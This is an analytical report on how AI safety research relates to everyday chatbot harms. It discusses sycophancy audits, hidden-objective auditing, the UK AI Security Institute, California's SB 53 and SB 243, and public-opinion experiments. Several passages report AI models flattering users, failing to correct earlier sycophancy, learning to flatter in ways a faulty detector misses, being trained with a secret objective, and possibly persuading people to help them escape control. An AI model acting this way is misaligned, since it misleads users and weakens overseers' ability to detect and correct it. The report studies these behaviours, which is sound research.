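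Automated audits make such testing much less work. In Anthropic's version, one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another model grades the transcript. The grader can check for flattery and deception in the same conversation, so adding a check for an everyday harm to an alignment audit takes little extra work. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Anthropic released a version of the tool, called Petri, for anyone to use.

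A model that scores well in an audit may still fail to correct earlier sycophancy. Anthropic also gave the same models old conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic, and asked them to continue. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could annoy users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. The tests could measure sycophancy, but Anthropic still had to decide how much disagreement users would accept.

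When a company's models act as user, subject and judge, all three may also share the company's blind spots, which is why Anthropic has people check some of the grades. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, relied more heavily on people. Two human graders scored 14 conversations of 20 turns each for every version of ChatGPT tested, in both the app and the API. Human grading is slower, but it provides a check on the automated scores.

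Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as the pattern that accompanies agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward made models less sycophantic. Their own mathematics supports this kind of penalty if the detector is reliable. A model trained against a faulty detector might learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses, as in Cotra's problem of covered tracks.

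Research on hidden goals uses similar methods. Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and had four teams investigate it, using its training data, behaviour and internal features. The model was built to test the teams' methods, so the experiment led to a paper but did not make a chatbot safer. The same methods could help explain why a model flatters some users and not others, though general methods like these take longer to benefit customers than a new set of training conversations does.

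### Did safety research help cause sycophancy?

Some critics blame AI safety research for sycophancy rather than crediting it for studying the problem. Haimes and Krawczuk, who host the podcast muckrAIkers, discuss Krawczuk's claim that the current wave of sycophantic AI wouldn't exist without the AI safety movement. Krawczuk argues that people who see a language model as an intelligence with values want to check its alignment, meaning whether those values match their own. To do that, they need it to behave like a person in situations they can recognise. Training on human feedback then makes this artificial person likeable, and users trust it more than they should.

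Krawczuk would prefer an interface that reminds people they are using a text predictor, for instance by showing other ways a sentence could have continued. Haimes largely agrees but avoids calling AI the sole cause of anyone's breakdown, since mental-health crises have many causes.

Part of the argument is hard to deny, because safety researchers did help develop training on human feedback, and Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy often gets worse in "the very stage intended to reduce misalignment". If they helped create sycophancy, some of their later work on it was repair and shouldn't count entirely as a benefit to users.

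The claim that there would be no sycophancy without AI safety goes too far, though. The podcast's own example of how easily people bond with machines is ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions and was not trained on human feedback. Replika's users were falling in love with their companions two years before ChatGPT. Krawczuk also accepts that companies adopted these training methods because they make models much more useful, so firms would have had good reason to develop them even without a philosophy of alignment. OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the company added user ratings in April 2025.

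Replacing human judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other models. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for "social harmony", it instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", though nobody had asked for flattery. A developer who wants a kind and supportive chatbot has to spell out that kindness includes telling people when they are mistaken.

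Haimes and Krawczuk also complain that Claude's filters for biological risk may flag people who merely discuss proteins, while safety techniques don't protect users from sycophancy. Anthropic runs a classifier for signs of suicide risk, which shows a banner with sources of help. But the banner appears only when a conversation touches on suicide or self-harm, so it doesn't help a user whose chatbot keeps agreeing that his wife is plotting against him.

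### Where the overlap ends

Weapons tests are much less useful than sycophancy research for improving how models respond to people in crisis. When SecureBio tests whether a model will get a dangerous sequence past DNA screening, the model should refuse. But refusing to talk to a suicidal person may leave them alone at the worst moment. The model has to withhold details of suicide methods while staying in the conversation, and judging whether it did this well takes clinical training.

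Anthropic's Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 78% of the longer scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. These tests check whether the model asks sensible questions and offers help without being overbearing, which virologists aren't trained to judge. Offering help also requires real services to refer people to, and Anthropic gets its list of crisis lines from ThroughLine, which maintains a checked network of services in more than 170 countries.

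Labs also know little about what happens after a conversation ends. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic could count flattering answers but couldn't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional, so referring them to one may leave them without help. Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterwards. Labs would learn far more about these users from a month of follow-up than from another thousand simulated chats, but follow-up would add nothing to a test of weapons knowledge.

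Even within everyday harm mitigation, a tool that solves one problem can make another worse. OpenAI's safety summaries give ChatGPT information from a user's earlier chats, and the Meta study found that models flatter users more when given information about them. OpenAI keeps the summaries separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which should reduce this risk, but it hasn't published a test of whether they affect sycophancy.

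The summaries may eventually help with catastrophic risks. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where someone could spread a dangerous project over several innocent-looking chats. The software might need few changes, but the psychiatrists who advised OpenAI on how long a suicidal remark stays relevant wouldn't know how long a question about a virus should count against a microbiology student.

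## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is partly a claim about psychology. If reading that AI might wipe out humanity makes people worry less about biased hiring software, then politicians and companies come under less pressure to fix it. Researchers can test this by showing people warnings and asking what worries them. Governments are harder to study because each makes only a few big decisions about AI, and nobody can rerun those decisions without the warnings.

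### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a few opening lines. A second group read about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

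Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk affected these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

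| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After reading the warnings, people thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the warnings had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one rating did. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed significance after the correction.

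The June experiment didn't reproduce the drop. It had more participants, and each of them rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The published figures imply a margin of error for June of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Participants in June thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

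The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that reading a frightening story about extinction makes people worry less about other problems. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a legislature has to decide which bills to take up first. Reading five headlines also takes only a few minutes, and the critics of 2023 were complaining about months of coverage.

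The people who divide up a lab's safety budget also differ from the participants. They know far more about AI than anyone could learn from five headlines, and they have to consider laws, customers and launch dates. A manager could remain very worried about suicidal users and still hire a virologist next.

The study measured concern about immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and its last experiment took place more than a year before the Raine family sued OpenAI. It didn't test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about chatbots that encourage delusions.

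*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the Zurich result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented. Both could be right, since the Zurich result is about readers and the argument is about institutions.

### Which dangers would make people act?

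For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and had to pick which would do most, and which least, to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than best, and existential risk came last. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental-health average. Without it, people would have picked mental-health messages as best and worst about equally often.

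Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. The other two work at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they wrote all the messages themselves, and the mental-health theme's result shows how much one badly chosen sentence can affect a theme that has only three. The test also measured what people said would move them, not what they did.

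Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* set out a plan for similar experiments in Britain and the United States. In a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, the group found that human extinction moved people least. It scored 14 on an index where environmental damage from AI scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. The other harms ranked in a different order in the American test, so campaigners shouldn't rely too much on either ranking, but extinction came last in both.

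Trippenbach and colleagues also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and have otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of a Belgian man's death in 2023, Sewell Setzer's in 2024 and Adam Raine's in 2025. The 2025 increase was by far the largest. Searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose at the same time, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. Search data are volatile, as the researchers admit, and can't show why people searched for a phrase. But they give little sign that concern about extinction kept the public from noticing these deaths.

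News coverage suggests the same conclusion. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the AI risks in news stories from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks appeared most often, while existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Hoes and Gilardi, however, say that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, citing earlier research on British headlines. A few prominent stories could have more influence than their number suggests, and a count of stories can't show what journalists would have written about if they hadn't covered existential risks.

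If extinction is such a poor recruiting message, people who worry about it have a reason to campaign on something else, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They want campaigners to start with concerns about children, relationships and jobs, then turn public anger into support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that the plan could stall after producing age limits and parental controls, without leading to audits.

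This strategy is nearly the reverse of what the distraction argument describes. People warning of catastrophe would be using the attention that present harms already receive rather than diverting it. Someone in the AI ethics community might still object that they will drop present harms once the issue has served their purpose, and the strategy is too new for anyone to know whether that will happen.

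### Britain drops bias

Britain's AI Security Institute focused partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias before it was renamed in February 2025, according to Meyer (2025). The UK government announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that under its new remit the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change".

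Those two statements are consistent only if the institute was already doing little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, supported that reading by saying the institute had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the department still planned to address bias, but through other programmes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports work on reducing discrimination. Kyle also wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that future dangers might come from the models themselves.

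Here a minister took an everyday harm off an institution's agenda and, in the same letter, gave growing catastrophic risks as a reason for its new focus. Few public documents come closer to describing crowding out. The letter doesn't establish that anyone spent less on bias, however. If the department's other programmes kept their budgets, the main loss was access to unreleased models, which the institute can examine and a grant programme usually can't.

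The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports experts' worry that the government was turning from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the institute's partnership with Ministry of Defence scientists, arguing that using advanced AI in defence itself creates security risks. Neither complaint is really about extinction. The pairing of bias with freedom of speech also suggests that ministers were considering Washington's views. JD Vance, the American vice president, had attacked heavy regulation and ideological bias in AI at a summit in Paris that week.

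Crimes against individuals stayed within the remit, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office to study them.

### A security institute studies loneliness

The AI Security Institute kept studying emotional reliance on chatbots after its change of name, though the topic sounds even further from national security than bias does. It published work on whether AI should behave like a person in September 2024, five months before the renaming, and has since run some of the largest experiments on the subject.

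*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from the institute and Oxford. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and talking about itself. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults was assigned one version and had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

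At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to warm versions became more attached. They felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction.

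Four weeks of conversation brought no measurable benefit to participants' psychological or social health. A lack of benefit isn't harm, but most people who use a chatbot for company don't have researchers watching over them. The more practical finding for training is that people later enjoyed a warm model less than their ratings of a first conversation predicted. A lab that relies on quick feedback will therefore tend to make its chatbot too warm, much as thumbs-up ratings helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering.

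One of the institute's staff also worked on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). For three weeks, Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

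The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers emotional dependence alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. A third of the British adults surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. During a Character.AI outage in June, hourly posts on a Reddit forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

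In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, gave two reasons for studying how AI influences people. The first is that people are already being harmed, with reported cases of suicide and fraud. The second is that influence over people is "foundational to many other threat chains in AI safety", because a model that wanted to escape human control might need to talk someone into helping it. People in AI safety who had paid little attention to lonely users could therefore care about them because of the risks they already worry about.

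Worry about catastrophe helped support the study of emotional reliance, which also benefited from a method that researchers developed to understand the inside of models. Either bias had no such connection to catastrophic risk, or nobody made one. The institute says it studies effects on society that are closely tied to what models can do, and leaves out more diffuse effects on the economy and the environment. Under that rule, a harm is more likely to be studied if someone can describe it as a capability.

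### California's two laws

In the autumn of 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots, two weeks apart.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Chatbots that offer companionship |
| Author | Senator Scott Wiener | Senator Steve Padilla |
| Sponsoring groups | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | None; Padilla put it forward himself |
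| Other supporters | Civil society and labour groups, AI safety groups, Anthropic | Online safety groups, including the Transparency Coalition |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report test results and serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Respond to users who express suicidal thoughts; tell minors that they are talking to AI and remind them to take breaks; keep sexual content from minors |
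| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million, sought by the attorney general | Lawsuits by families |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The laws had different origins. After Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 243 grew out of children's experiences with chatbots. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, joined Padilla on stage to promote it in July 2025 (StateScoop, 2025).

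Neither bill seems to have held up the other, even though a legislature has limited time. The same Assembly committee considered both that summer. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for SB 243 when it passed the Senate in June, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla reports final votes on the chatbot bill of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. The final Senate vote was on 11 September, the day the Assembly committee examined SB 53 again.

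Both bills became weaker during the legislative process. SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and it no longer protected contractors as whistleblowers. The committee attributed such changes to the concerns of opponents, who included groups representing technology companies, although Anthropic supported the bill.

SB 243 also lost its audit requirement before it passed. The August version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025), would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, as slot machines do. The final law omits that rule, which came closest of anything in the bill to addressing the commercial motive behind a flattering chatbot. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills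 amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that industry groups warned that California's AI and online safety bills went too far and violated the constitutional right to free speech.

Both bills lost their audit requirements within the same few months. If one cause had been gaining at the other's expense, one bill should have grown stronger as the other weakened. Pressure from industry explains the losses better than rivalry between people who worry about bioweapons and people who worry about harm to teenagers.

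SB 53 didn't leave California legislators unwilling to act on everyday harm. As enacted, it makes a large developer explain how it handles catastrophic risks but sets no standard for handling them well, whereas SB 243 requires particular features in a product and lets a family sue if they are missing. Legislators have also kept working to expand protection for children. In April 2026 the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) announced that two further chatbot bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, had passed their first committees easily. A third, SB 300, had won a 38–0 Senate vote before reaching the Assembly committee in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026).

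SB 53 also created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with three of its 14 seats for labour organisations and three for people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Provisions like this probably made it easier for groups concerned about inequality to support a bill about weapons and loss of control. SB 243 didn't need such provisions to win support, because few people in politics want to argue against protecting children from chatbots.

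Researchers can't easily use SB 53 to test for crowding out inside labs, because SB 243 came into force on the same day and the effects of the two laws are hard to separate at a company that has to follow both.

### The fight over federal override

Supporters of SB 53 and SB 243 shared a problem, because Congress can override state laws. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought SB 53 could become a model for other states unless Congress stopped them. Padilla had raised the same concern about SB 243 in July, when it was still a bill.

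In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children, and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, fought the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with an exception for child safety, then abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

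People worried about catastrophe gained a great deal from that vote, although other concerns drove it. A ban would probably have made SB 53 useless before it became law. The argument that helped turn Blackburn against the ban was about children and didn't mention bioweapons. Child safety wasn't the only reason the ban failed, since state governors, attorneys general and musicians also opposed it.

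The arrangement lasts only while opponents attack child-safety and catastrophic-risk laws together. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override them, except for those on child safety. If Congress passed such a law, SB 243 might survive while SB 53 didn't, and parents' groups would have less reason to defend a law about catastrophic risk.

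Some politicians have taken up both causes. In the autumn of 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced two bills about a month apart. One would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing for dangers such as loss of control, and the other would ban AI companions for minors. But introducing a bill takes very little of Congress's time, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if the two bills had to compete for a vote.
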